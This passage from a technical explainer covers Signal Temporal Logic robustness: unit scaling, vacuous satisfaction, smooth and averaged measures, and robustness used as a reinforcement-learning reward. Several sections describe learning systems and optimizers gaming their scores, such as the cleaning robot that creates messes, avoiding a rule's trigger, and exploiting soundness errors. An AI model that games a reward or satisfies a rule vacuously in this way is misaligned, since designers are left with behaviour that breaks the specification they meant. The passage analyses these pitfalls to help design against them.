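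| Factor applied to speed | Violations found by Breach | Violations found by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| 1 | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 10 | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

This pattern occurs because robustness is the minimum of the margins. When the speed numbers are tiny, speed almost always has the smaller margin, so the tool lowers robustness by making the car go faster. When they are large, the engine has the smaller margin, and the tool uses its runs on a limit it can't break.

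Scaling the speed numbers by a factor of 10 brings them close to the rpm numbers, but it cut Breach's average across five versions of this rule from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4. Similar scales don't help if the part with the smaller margin is the wrong part to pursue.

The new method never compares the two margins. It treats the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. In each round, the method picks one part of the rule and tries to break that part alone. It values each part by the progress so far,

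$$\frac{\text{highest margin seen} - \text{latest margin}}{\text{highest margin seen}},$$

and mostly picks the part with the higher value, while still trying the other from time to time. The units cancel in this fraction. For an "or" rule, which fails only if both parts fail at the same moment, the method measures one part only at moments when the other already fails. With a factor of 10, it averaged 27.6 successes on the same five versions. It also beat Breach's average in all eleven groups of rules that Zhang and colleagues left in their original units.

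This remedy works for finding violations, because breaking either part of an "and" rule breaks the whole rule. It doesn't work for a car that has to respect both limits at once, or for a planner that has to rank one run against another. Those uses require someone to decide how many rpm are as bad as 1 km/h. Units don't cause problems if only the sign matters, or if all the margins share a unit and an equal shortfall in each is equally serious. Even then, the minimum hides changes in every part except the worst, an effect known as shadowing.

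### Keeping a rule by avoiding its condition

Because "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", its robustness is $\max(-\rho(A), \rho(B))$. The rule "always, if within 10 metres of a pedestrian, drive at 20 km/h or less" therefore gives a score of $\max(d - 10,\ 20 - v)$ at each moment, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres and $v$ is the speed in km/h. A car that passes a pedestrian at 5 metres and 15 km/h scores max(−5, 5) = 5 at that moment. A car that drives at 60 km/h and never comes within 40 metres of a pedestrian scores at least 30. Within 10 metres of a pedestrian, the score can't exceed 20 even if the car is stationary, but it can rise without limit as the distance grows.

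For this rule, the incentive is mostly harmless, since staying away from pedestrians is safe. It becomes harmful when the job requires meeting the condition. For example, a taxi that must reach each passenger within 10 minutes of accepting a booking can satisfy the rule by never accepting one. The designer then needs a separate rule that requires the taxi to accept bookings.

Engineers who verify computer chips call this kind of empty compliance vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of a rule about responding to requests, which holds automatically if no request ever arrives. They cite IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. Those passes were presumably accidental, but when a system maximizes robustness, training or search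 may favor behavior that produces them.

An implication in a rule can also distort the score when the rule is broken. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a system must answer every request with a grant within 2 time units. A request or grant counts only if its signal reaches 4. In the example trace, the request signal reaches 5 but the grant signal reaches only 1. The grant signal falls 3 short, yet the robustness is max(4 − 5, 1 − 4) = −1, which reflects how much the request signal would have to drop before it stopped counting as a request. For an optimizer that controlled both signals, weakening the requests would be easier than fixing the grants.

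Ferrère and colleagues solve this by labelling each signal as an input or an output. Their "output robustness" treats the inputs as fixed and scores the trace at −3. If a trace contains no requests, its output robustness is infinite, so a tester knows that the trace hasn't exercised the rule. Another measure, "input vacuity", gives the distance between the inputs and ones that would trigger the rule.

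These labels work well when the tester controls the requests. They would be dangerous in a reward if the system could influence its own inputs, because it could earn an infinite score by suppressing every request. This loophole is harmless if the system can't affect the rule's condition, or if the designer would be happy for the system to avoid triggering it.

Implications are common, appearing in 12 of the 29 benchmark rules that Khandait and colleagues list. One competing tool, ATheNA, combines robustness with measures that its developers write by hand, and they weight each by how much they trust it. For two of the four rules of the form "if the car shifts into this gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds", they gave robustness no weight. This may be partly because gears are whole numbers, so a margin measured in gears is a poor indication of how close the car is to shifting.

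### Margin beyond compliance

For a speed limit of 50 km/h, the margin is $50 - v$, where $v$ is the car's speed in km/h. A car at 49 km/h scores 1, a car at 20 km/h scores 30 and a parked car scores 50, although all three obey the limit. A planner that maximizes robustness will therefore accept drawbacks that the rule doesn't mention, such as delay. Adding "reach the destination within 10 minutes" rules out parking, because the combined score is the smaller of the two margins and a parked car misses the destination. But the planner still gains from driving more slowly than the limit requires whenever speed has the smaller margin.

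Some margins have a maximum. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of robustness to adjust the movements of a robot arm. In its introductory example, a signal must pass through a band between 0.4 and 0.6 and avoid another region. The margin inside the band is $0.1 - |x - 0.5|$, which is at most 0.1, at the centre. One of the paper's signals scores exactly 0.1, so no other signal could do better. Rewarding a margin above zero only favors the middle of the band, which an engineer would probably want anyway.

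The surplus can also be extra equipment. Smith and Leahy plan routes for teams of robots and count the suitable robots in a region. If a task needs one robot with an infrared sensor, sending one scores 0 and sending two scores 1. Their planner maximizes robustness, which a spare can raise provided that every other part of the plan has a margin too. A spare is useful if robots break down but is otherwise wasted.

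Some surplus robustness is useful because real systems don't follow their plans exactly. Fainekos and Pappas show that if a system always stays within $\delta$ of its planned trace, it will satisfy the rule whenever the plan's robustness is above $\delta$. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, and its actual distance can differ from the plan by up to 0.3 metres. The car is certain to satisfy the rule if it plans to pass at 2.4 metres, but it might come too close if it plans to pass at 2.1. Planning to pass at 12 metres gives no more protection than planning to pass at 2.4.

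The margin must also allow for gaps in the log. If a car records its distance once a second and that distance changes by at most 2 metres per second, the true distance can fall up to 1 metre below the reading closest in time. A recorded margin of more than 1 metre is enough to cover that drop.

A designer can therefore cap the score at the useful margin with $\min(\rho, \delta)$, which leaves the sign unchanged. The first section described a policy that passes pedestrians at 1.9 metres in nine runs out of ten and at 12 metres in the tenth. With a cap of 0.3, its average score drops from 0.91 to −0.06, below the 0.1 of a policy that always passes at 2.1 metres. Even with the cap, a policy that passes at 1.9 metres in one run out of ten and at 2.3 metres in the others averages 0.26, which is still higher than the score of the policy that never breaks the rule.

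## Replacing the minimum with averages and smooth functions

Suppose a delivery robot has to meet ten requirements at once and misses each of them by 1 metre. Its robustness is −1, because "and" takes the smallest margin. If it then fixes nine of the ten, its robustness is still −1. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) argues that this effect, called shadowing, makes improvements harder for a learning system to find.

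Many learning algorithms make small random changes to a policy and keep the ones that raise the score. If a change is equally likely to improve or worsen each of the ten margins, independently of the others, it improves all ten about once in 1,024 tries. Only those changes raise the minimum when the margins are tied, whereas about half of all changes raise the sum.

"Always" has the same problem because it takes the smallest margin over time. In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) call it "masking" when one part of a formula hides the others, and "locality" when a single moment determines the score. Both effects also hamper methods that follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to a plan raise the score fastest, because the gradient depends only on the worst part at the worst moment.

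With "or" and "eventually", only the best-scoring part determines the score, and this can stop a search completely. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a vehicle travels from (0, 0) to (8, 0) in eight steps of at most 1.5 units each. At least one of its nine recorded positions must lie inside a given circle. In the initial plan, the second position was the closest to the circle's centre, so an optimizer using a near-exact version of the maximum moved only that position towards it. The optimizer got stuck because the second position can be at most 1.5 units from the start, which wasn't far enough to reach the circle, although later positions could have reached it.

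### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

The most common smooth replacement is log-sum-exp. For margins $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and a positive number $\beta$, it uses

$$
\min{}_\beta(a) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\beta a_i}, \qquad
\max{}_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\beta a_i}.
$$

Every margin now has some influence, though the extreme ones have the most. A larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true minimum or maximum, but also brings back shadowing.

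The smooth minimum is never above the true one, so it can only understate the score. The smooth maximum can exceed the true one by up to $(\ln m)/\beta$, which breaks soundness. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and a car must be inside its destination zone during at least one of 100 recorded moments. A car that waits 0.1 metres outside the zone the whole time scores $-0.1 + (\ln 100)/10 = 0.36$. A car that is 0.3 metres inside the zone for one moment and far away the rest of the time scores 0.30, so the car that never arrives gets the higher score.

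Optimizers do exploit this error. In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot that had to stay out of a red zone until it reached a green one. They searched for the lowest-effort path whose log-sum-exp score was at least zero. The search started from a path that cut 1.5 centimetres into the red zone and ended with one that cut in by 5.8 centimetres. When the search started from a path that stayed 30 centimetres clear of the zone, the optimizer still returned one that broke the rules.

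Subtracting the largest possible error, $(\ln m)/\beta$, from the smooth maximum makes the score safe, meaning that a positive value guarantees compliance. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) achieves the same guarantee by replacing the maximum with a weighted mean, which can't exceed the maximum. However, some compliant traces now fail. In the car example, subtracting 0.46 gives the car that did enter the zone a score of −0.16.

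### Averages

A simpler idea is to replace the minimum over time with the mean, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \rho(\varphi, t)$, so that improving any moment raises the score. But a trace that breaks the rule can then score higher than one that keeps it. For example, a trace with margins (3, 3, 3, 3, −0.5) breaks the rule at the last step and averages 2.3, while one with margins (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) never breaks it and averages 0.1. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that engineers who used such averages therefore had to add constraints to guarantee compliance.

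Their own solution, which they introduced in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019), uses two different averages. The margins $\eta_i$ are first scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The score for "and" is then

$$
A(\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m)=
\begin{cases}
\sqrt[m]{\prod_i (1+\eta_i)}-1 & \text{if every } \eta_i > 0,\\[4pt]
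\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min(\eta_i, 0) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

If any part fails, the formula counts positive margins as zero before averaging, so good parts can't cancel out bad ones. With margins of 0.8 and −0.5, the score is −0.25. Varnai and Dimarogonas reprint this formula with $\max(\eta_i, 0)$ in the second line, which would give the same broken rule a score of 0.4. This is presumably a misprint, since they also list the measure as sound.

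If every part holds, the score is a geometric mean, which is sensitive to a single low margin but still rises when other margins improve. Margins of 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.2, and margins of 0.2 and 1 score 0.55, although the minimum is 0.2 in both cases.

"Always" is scored like "and", with moments in place of parts. "Eventually" is scored the same way with the signs reversed, so once the rule holds, its score is the average of the positive margins over the whole time window, counting all other moments as zero. A robot that meets a condition by 0.5 at one moment out of four scores 0.125, and one that does so at all four scores 0.5. One such moment is enough to satisfy the rule, so the score adds a preference for arriving early and staying long.

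That preference can be useful. Mehdipour and colleagues planned routes for a robot that had to visit two regions, then added random noise to its controls. The plan that maximized a log-sum-exp score broke the rule in 58% of simulations, compared with an average of 41% for the plan that maximized their own score. The second plan kept the robot in each region for longer, so a disturbance at one moment mattered less, though in other tasks staying longer wastes time.

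### Why no replacement has everything

Varnai and Dimarogonas list six properties that an "and" operator should have if its score is to guide learning.

| Property | Meaning | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The score is zero or more exactly when the rule holds | Yes | Yes |
| Idempotence and commutativity | Equal margins of $\rho$ score $\rho$, and order doesn't matter | Yes | Yes |
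| Weak smoothness | The score never jumps, and its slopes can jump only where margins tie for the minimum | Yes | No |
| Shadow-lifting | When all margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score | No | Yes |
| Boundedness | The score lies between the smallest and largest margins | Yes | Yes |
| Scale-invariance | Doubling every margin doubles the score | Yes | No |

The minimum is weakly smooth by the paper's definition, although the paper's table lists it as not weakly smooth. Wherever one margin is strictly the smallest, the minimum equals that margin, so its slopes are constant there.

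They ask only for weak smoothness because no "and" operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere (their Proposition 1). To see why these three properties conflict, let $A(x, y)$ be the score of a rule with two parts whose margins are $x$ and $y$, and suppose that $A$ has all three.

1. Fix some $y > 0$ and let $x$ increase through zero. The rule fails while $x$ is negative and holds from $x = 0$ onwards, so by soundness $A$ is negative before that point and at least zero from there on. A smooth function can't jump, so $A(0, y) = 0$.
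2. This is true for every positive $y$, and idempotence gives $A(0, 0) = 0$. If we start at (0, 0) and increase only $y$, the score therefore stays at zero, which means that the slope $\partial A/\partial y$ at (0, 0) is zero.
3. By the same argument with $x$ and $y$ swapped, $\partial A/\partial x$ at (0, 0) is also zero.
4. Close to any point, the slopes of a smooth function determine how it changes. If both margins rise from 0 to a tiny $\varepsilon$, then $A(\varepsilon, \varepsilon) \approx \left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial y}\right)\varepsilon = 0$, with an error much smaller than $\varepsilon$.
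5. But idempotence requires $A(\varepsilon, \varepsilon) = \varepsilon$, which is a contradiction.

The conflict occurs at the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule, where a designer most needs the score to be reliable. The minimum isn't smooth, because it has a kink wherever two margins tie, and the plain mean isn't sound. The arithmetic-geometric mean jumps at the boundary. For example, margins of 0.0001 and 0.44 score 0.20, but if the smaller margin drops to zero, so does the score.

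Uzun and colleagues give up idempotence instead. Their measure also combines a geometric mean with an average of the negative parts, but it adds a small constant that removes the jump. With the constant from their examples, two margins of 0.1 score 0.0999, which is almost exact. Two margins of 0.0001 score only 0.000019, so the score is nearly flat close to the boundary. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a sound and smooth score. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a simplified version of the measure.

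Shadow-lifting has a drawback too. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that an idempotent operator with this property can't be associative, so two engineers who write the same rule with different brackets can get different scores for the same trace. For example, the arithmetic-geometric mean of the margins −0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is −0.2 when all three are combined at once. If we first combine the −0.6 with one of the others, the result is −0.15, and if we first combine the two positive margins, it is −0.3. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways to turn logic into numbers, none of which has every property that the paper treats as desirable.

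### A measure designed for learning

Varnai and Dimarogonas then constructed a measure with all six of their properties. Let $r$ be the smallest margin, and let $\delta_i = (\rho_i - r)/|r|$ be the relative distance of each margin $\rho_i$ from it. The score is a weighted average,

$$
A = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad
w_i = e^{-\nu\delta_i}, \qquad
v_i =
\begin{cases}
r\,e^{-\delta_i} & \text{if } r<0,\\
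\rho_i & \text{if } r>0,
\end{cases}
$$

and zero if $r = 0$. The smallest margin has the largest weight. When the rule is broken, the formula also replaces every margin with a negative number, so that the score can't become positive. As $\nu$ increases, the score approaches the ordinary minimum. Affeldt and colleagues checked by computer that this measure is shadow-lifting, and they found that the original proof sketch had left out some cases.

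The measure can fall when a margin improves. Suppose one margin is stuck at −1 and $\nu = 3$, the value that Varnai and Dimarogonas used in their experiments. If the other margin improves from −1 to −0.5, the score rises from −1 to −0.93. If it improves further to +1, so that the car now keeps the second rule comfortably, the score falls back to −0.998. The score is highest when the second margin is about −0.63, which still breaks the rule, so a system that could not fix the first breach would have a small incentive to keep breaking the second rule. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any measure with all six properties must sometimes fall in this way. Shadow-lifting makes the score rise at first, but the other properties force it back towards −1 as the second margin grows.

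They tested the measure on a simulated robot that started halfway between two small circular regions. It had to visit both regions in every 4-second window of a 10-second run, using as little energy as possible. A run could fail because the learning algorithm could settle on a pattern of visits that would have required the robot to exceed its top speed. In some runs, a controller guided the robot either weakly or strongly towards the correct pattern. For each combination, the table gives the share of 25 runs that found a workable solution.

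| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New measure | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the new measure succeeded, it led to a compliant policy 20–25% faster than the minimum did. But without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 21 runs and the new measure in 15. With so few runs the gap could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that removing shadowing makes learning more reliable. The arithmetic-geometric mean did worst at every level of guidance, even though it also removes shadowing. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that its jumps disrupted the algorithm and that it rewards large improvements in one part too much. The experiment also covered only one task, with two regions and one learning algorithm.

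### How averages dilute a violation

A sound average has the correct sign, but its size can be very misleading. Suppose a trace has 100 steps and breaks a rule at one of them, with a margin of −0.5. Its arithmetic-geometric mean is −0.5/100 = −0.005. A trace with a margin of −0.01 at every step scores −0.01, which is worse. The minimum reverses the ranking, with scores of −0.5 and −0.01. If the rule is about clearance from pedestrians, the average scores one serious near miss as better than a long series of trivial shortfalls.

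The effect also grows with the length of the trace. If the same breach occurs once in 1,000 steps, the score is −0.0005. A system that can add harmless steps to its run can therefore improve its score without correcting anything.

A power mean reduces the dilution. Instead of averaging the negative margins directly, it uses

$$-\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\min(\eta_i,0)|^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$, this is the ordinary average. With $q = 10$, the single breach in 100 steps scores −0.32 and the steady shortfall still scores −0.01, so the ranking matches the minimum's again. As $q$ increases further, the score approaches the minimum and shadowing returns.

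Damera and colleagues measured dilution on the path that cut 1.5 centimetres into the red zone. The robot then waited just outside the zone for either 3 or 130 seconds. For each score, they calculated the weight on the violating moments, which is how much the score would rise per metre if all those moments improved by the same amount.

| Score | Value after 3 s wait (metres) | Weight, 3 s wait | Weight, 130 s wait |
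|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | −0.015 | | |
| Power mean, $q = 1$ | −0.0001 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Power mean, $q = 10$ | −0.009 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Log-sum-exp, corrected to be sound | −0.076 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With $q = 1$, the score understates the violation by a factor of 150. The corrected log-sum-exp is sound, but most of its weight goes to the long wait instead of the violation, because hundreds of harmless moments each get a small share.

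Sparsemax is Damera and colleagues' own measure. It gives exactly zero weight to margins beyond a certain distance from the worst one, so adding harmless moments can't dilute the violation. The zero weights also save computation. In *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), the same group solved planning problems for two robot arms up to 27 times faster than with the corrected log-sum-exp.

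The measure is pessimistic, though. It scored the path at −0.110 when the true value was −0.015, and a similar error on a compliant path could make an optimizer reject it. Damera and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the optimizer cannot detect when a moment with zero weight is about to become critical. They accept this limited form of shadowing to keep the weight on the violation.

### When a separate check is enough

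The argument for averages is that a faithful score is useless to a system that can't learn from it. The vehicle in Uzun and colleagues' example needed a score that responded to all nine positions, even if that score distorted the true margin. An engineer can correct the distortion afterwards, because checking whether a finished trace keeps a rule takes little computation. Such a check is built into the arithmetic-geometric mean, which tests whether any margin is zero or below before choosing the formula.

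This works well when a planner produces several complete candidates and the simulation is accurate. The plan with margins (3, 3, 3, 3, −0.5) fails the check, and the average is then used only to choose among compliant plans. But if the search finds only plans that violate the rule, the check can only reject them. Including the check in the search as a constraint is better, if the optimizer can handle the kinks of the exact minimum.

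A yes-or-no check also doesn't measure safety margins. In the red-zone experiment, Damera and colleagues asked for a margin of 0.2 metres under each score. The path from the power mean with $q = 1$ would have passed a yes-or-no check, but its true margin was less than a millimetre. The paths from the corrected log-sum-exp and sparsemax had margins of 0.218 and 0.248 metres. An engineer who needs 0.2 metres therefore has to compare the exact minimum with 0.2 rather than zero.

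For a learned policy, checking recorded runs gives only an estimate of how often the policy breaks the rule, because chance affects each run. And in an emergency where every manoeuvre breaks the rule, the choice of manoeuvre depends entirely on the score, so any dilution in the score can affect it.

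## Turning a formal rule into a reward

A designer who wants a learning system to follow a rule can use the rule's robustness as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), Li, Vasile and Belta proposed this as an answer to reward hacking, also called specification gaming. They argue that rewards based on rules of thumb often fail to capture a complex task. A policy that maximizes such a reward may break the specification, and it is hard to prove that a higher reward means better compliance. One of their examples, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up a mess and may learn to make more messes to clean up.

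Temporal logic removes part of that incentive. Suppose the rule is "always, if there is a mess, eventually clean it up". Its robustness is a minimum over time, not a count, so cleaning up ten messes scores no higher than cleaning up one. But a robot that makes a mess and then cleans it up still obeys the rule. If the designer doesn't want that, the rule has to forbid making messes.

### Reaching a goal and avoiding obstacles

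In the simpler of Li and colleagues' two simulated tasks, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a goal and stay there without entering either of two round obstacles. They write the rule as

$$FG(d_g < 0.2)\ \wedge\ G(d_1 > r_1 \wedge d_2 > r_2),$$

where $d_g$ is the distance from the tip to the goal, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the centres of the obstacles, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the obstacles' radii. The definitions of robustness then give the reward directly:

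$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_t \min_{t' \ge t}\big(0.2 - d_g(t')\big),\ \ \min_t \min\big(d_1(t) - r_1,\ d_2(t) - r_2\big)\Big).$$

If the tip ends 0.05 from the goal and never comes closer than 0.1 to the edge of an obstacle, the score is min(0.15, 0.1) = 0.1.

On a finite trace, the score for "eventually always" depends only on the last step. The smallest margin from time $t$ onwards never falls as $t$ increases, so its maximum over $t$ is the margin at the last step. An arm that reaches the goal at the last of its 200 steps therefore scores as well as one that arrives early and stays.

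The harder task had three obstacles and three goals, which the arm had to visit in a fixed order without returning to any of them. Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-made rewards. For the simpler task, the first gave 5 points near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The second was a weighted sum of distances, $-c_1 d_g + c_2(d_1 + d_2)$, with weights from a grid search. The rewards for the harder task were similar but also accounted for the order of the goals.

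On the simpler task, the tuned sum of distances did about as well as robustness. On the harder task, robustness did much better than both alternatives, and the points-based reward produced no useful policy. But Li and colleagues measured success by average robustness, which only one of the three rewards trains a system to maximize. They chose it because the hand-made rewards had different scales and because positive robustness guarantees compliance. The share of runs that kept the rule would have had the same advantages without favoring any of the three rewards.

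Their test on a physical robot is more convincing because it used a separate measure of success. The robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster and open its gripper at the right moment. With the temporal logic reward it succeeded in all ten trials, but with a hand-made reward it never learned when to open the gripper. The researchers tuned the hand-made reward's weights by trial and error because an exhaustive search was infeasible on a real robot. Better weights might have narrowed the gap.

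Robustness needed some manual work too. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's margins to match the others because of the scale problem described earlier. Unlike Varnai and Dimarogonas, they see an advantage in shadowing because it makes the system concentrate on whichever requirement is currently limiting its score.

### One score for a whole trace

Suppose two cars are at the same spot and travelling at the same speed, but a minute ago one passed within 1.6 metres of a pedestrian. That car's robustness under the 2-metre rule can't rise above −0.4, whatever it does now. Most learning algorithms assume that the reward for an action depends only on the current state and the action, which is called the Markov property. Robustness breaks this assumption because it also depends on the past. Adding the whole history to the state would restore the property, but Bozkurt and colleagues point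 out that this becomes intractable for rules that cover long periods.

Li and colleagues solve this by giving no reward until the episode ends, then giving a reward equal to the robustness of the whole trace. If all episodes have the same length, the best policy is the one with the highest expected robustness. That is not always the policy most likely to keep the rule, as the example of passing pedestrians at 12 metres showed. The system also has to work out which of its several hundred actions affected the reward.

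In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of reward on five simulated tasks. A two-legged robot on rough ground stayed safe in 98% of test episodes but never reached the end of the course. A lunar lander stayed safe in 92% but never completed its landing task. Berducci and colleagues suggest that one dominant requirement had hidden the others.

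A planner can avoid the problem because it scores complete candidate traces before it acts. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes a planner that uses a neural network trained to predict how a system responds to actions. The planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted trace has the highest robustness, carries out the first action and then plans again. It looked only ten steps ahead, yet consistently kept a pole balanced on a cart for the full 200 steps. But it optimizes the rule only over that short horizon, and its plans are only as good as the network's predictions.

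### Scoring an unfinished trace

Another way to give earlier feedback is to bound the final score using the trace so far. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a robustness interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest robustness the finished trace could still have.

In the pedestrian trace from the first section, once the readings 5.0 and 3.1 metres are in, the final robustness can't exceed 1.1, the lowest margin so far. It can't fall below −2 either, because a distance can't be negative. The interval is therefore [−2, 1.1]. The third reading, 1.6 metres, shrinks it to [−2, −0.4]. The upper end is now negative, so the car has broken the rule whatever happens next. Similarly, a lower end above zero means the finished trace will keep the rule.

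These intervals guarantee a correct early verdict, but they don't by themselves define a reward with a known best policy. For a rule that covers a whole episode, they can also stay too wide to be useful until near the end. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore prefer to use them as triggers for rewards, with rules that cover only a few steps.

*Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) uses a sliding window to give a reward at every step. The reward is the robustness of the most recent part of the trace, using a window just long enough to evaluate the rule. The paper's stated goal is to maximize the expected robustness of the whole trace, but its algorithm maximizes the sum of the window scores, so high scores in many windows can offset a low score in one.

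Singh and Saha also replace the minimum with a smooth measure that is deliberately unsound. With the parameter from their worked examples, margins of −0.1, 1 and 1 score about 0.50, although the negative margin means the system has broken one of the three requirements. They argue that a reward doesn't need soundness, because a rule that is too strict to satisfy can still lead to good behavior. Their argument is reasonable if somebody checks the finished policy against the exact rule.

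Adalat and Belardinelli use a monitor, a small automaton with numerical registers. A register stores the highest value so far for "eventually" and the lowest for "always". At every step, the system's reward is the current value of the whole formula, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight. The monitor needs only a few registers for each part of the formula, however long the trace is. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the reward register always holds the formula's correct value.

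This proof applies to the register, not to the return, which sums the register's values over all steps. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the rule is "eventually at the goal". A system that gets to 0.6 at once and stays there earns 6. A system that scores 0 for five steps and 1 for the other five earns only 5, even though it reaches the goal and the first system doesn't.

Each environment also came with a hand-written reward, which the earlier comparison of these monitors with yes-or-no rewards left out. The hand-written reward led to higher task completion than the graded monitor in nine of the twelve environments. In Taxi, where a car picks up and delivers passengers, task completion was 71% with the hand-written reward and 53% with the monitor. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, it was 40% with the hand-written reward and 42% with the monitor.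 Adalat and Belardinelli note that some of the hand-written rewards used information that their monitors didn't have.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that follows the trace and outputs rewards according to its own state. That state gives the system a compact memory. The policy takes both the environment's state and the machine's state as input, so it doesn't need the full history.

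Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL conditions to move the machine from one state to the next. In one task, a robot in a grid world has to pick up a key and then open a door. The machine rewards each stage, whereas the environment rewards only opening the door. They trained five systems with each reward and judged all of them by the environment's reward. On a 7-by-7 grid, both groups averaged 0.97 out of 1. On a 12-by-12 grid, the systems trained with the machine's reward averaged 0.98 and the others 0.20, which is what one success in five would give.

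Whether the best policy completes the task depends on the rewards the designer chooses, and the paper doesn't prove that it will. Even with sensible rewards, a learner can get stuck on a worse policy. In another task, a cart had to balance a pole while it moved to region A on its left and then to region B on its right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. The best policy clearly goes to B, but some trained policies stayed near A and collected about 800 points, compared with about 3,000 for those that finished the task.

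To fix this, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described the trap in STL. A second machine ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200:

$$F_{[100,200]}\,G_{[0,300]}(x < 0).$$

With this addition, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points. The penalty was evidently enough, even though a stuck cart loses at most the last 100 of its 500 steps, because the episode cannot end before step 400.

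Bozkurt and colleagues build the machine automatically from the STL rule and prove something about its best policy. Suppose a robot must return to a region within 30 steps each time it leaves. The machine starts a timer at each departure, and the policy sees the timers in place of the full history. At each step the machine pays a reward $r$ if it is in an accepting state, one that is consistent with keeping the rule. The theory discounts later rewards by $1-r$ after such a step, so a run that earns the full reward at every step has a return of

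$$r + r(1-r) + r(1-r)^2 + \dots = 1.$$

No run can have a return above 1, so a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 must earn the full reward at every step. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that such a policy follows the rule with probability 1, but their proof doesn't cover policies with lower expected returns. When a robot has several obligations at once, the machine divides the reward between them, so a run that misses one deadline can still earn most of the reward.

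The method was tested in five simulated environments. The rule required a signal, such as the position of a robot's hand, to rise above 3 and later fall below −3. After each of these visits, the signal had to return to the middle within 30 steps, and it always had to stay between −6 and 6. The reward machine led to policies that always or almost always satisfied this rule. The alternatives received robustness as a reward at every step and used either a record of up to 500 past readings or a neural network with its own memory. They did far worse once the rule included the 30-step deadline.

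The researchers also tried a version of the machine with yes-or-no conditions instead of graded ones. It followed the rule about as often, though usually by smaller margins. The machine's memory therefore seems to have mattered more for compliance in these tasks than the grading did. The experiments used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the discount factors in the theory, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

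### Funnels and tubes

A designer can also turn a rule about time into a target that changes with time. The policy then needs a clock but no record of the past. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

$$r_t = \rho(s_t) - m(t), \qquad m(t) = \rho_{\max} - w_\infty - (w_0 - w_\infty)e^{-lt},$$

where $\rho(s_t)$ is the margin of the current state alone, $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest possible margin and $m(t)$ is the margin required at time $t$. The requirement starts out loose and tightens like a funnel. The constant $l$ sets how fast this happens, so that the required margin reaches zero when the rule takes effect.

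Suppose a robot starts up to 20 metres from a target and has to be within 2 metres of it from 10 seconds onwards. With $\rho_{\max} = 2$, $w_0 = 20$ and $w_\infty = 1$, the funnel allows a distance of 20 metres at the start, 5.4 metres after 5 seconds and 2 metres after 10. After that it narrows towards 1 metre. For an "eventually" rule, the designer has to choose a deadline for the condition in advance, so the funnel is stricter than the rule.

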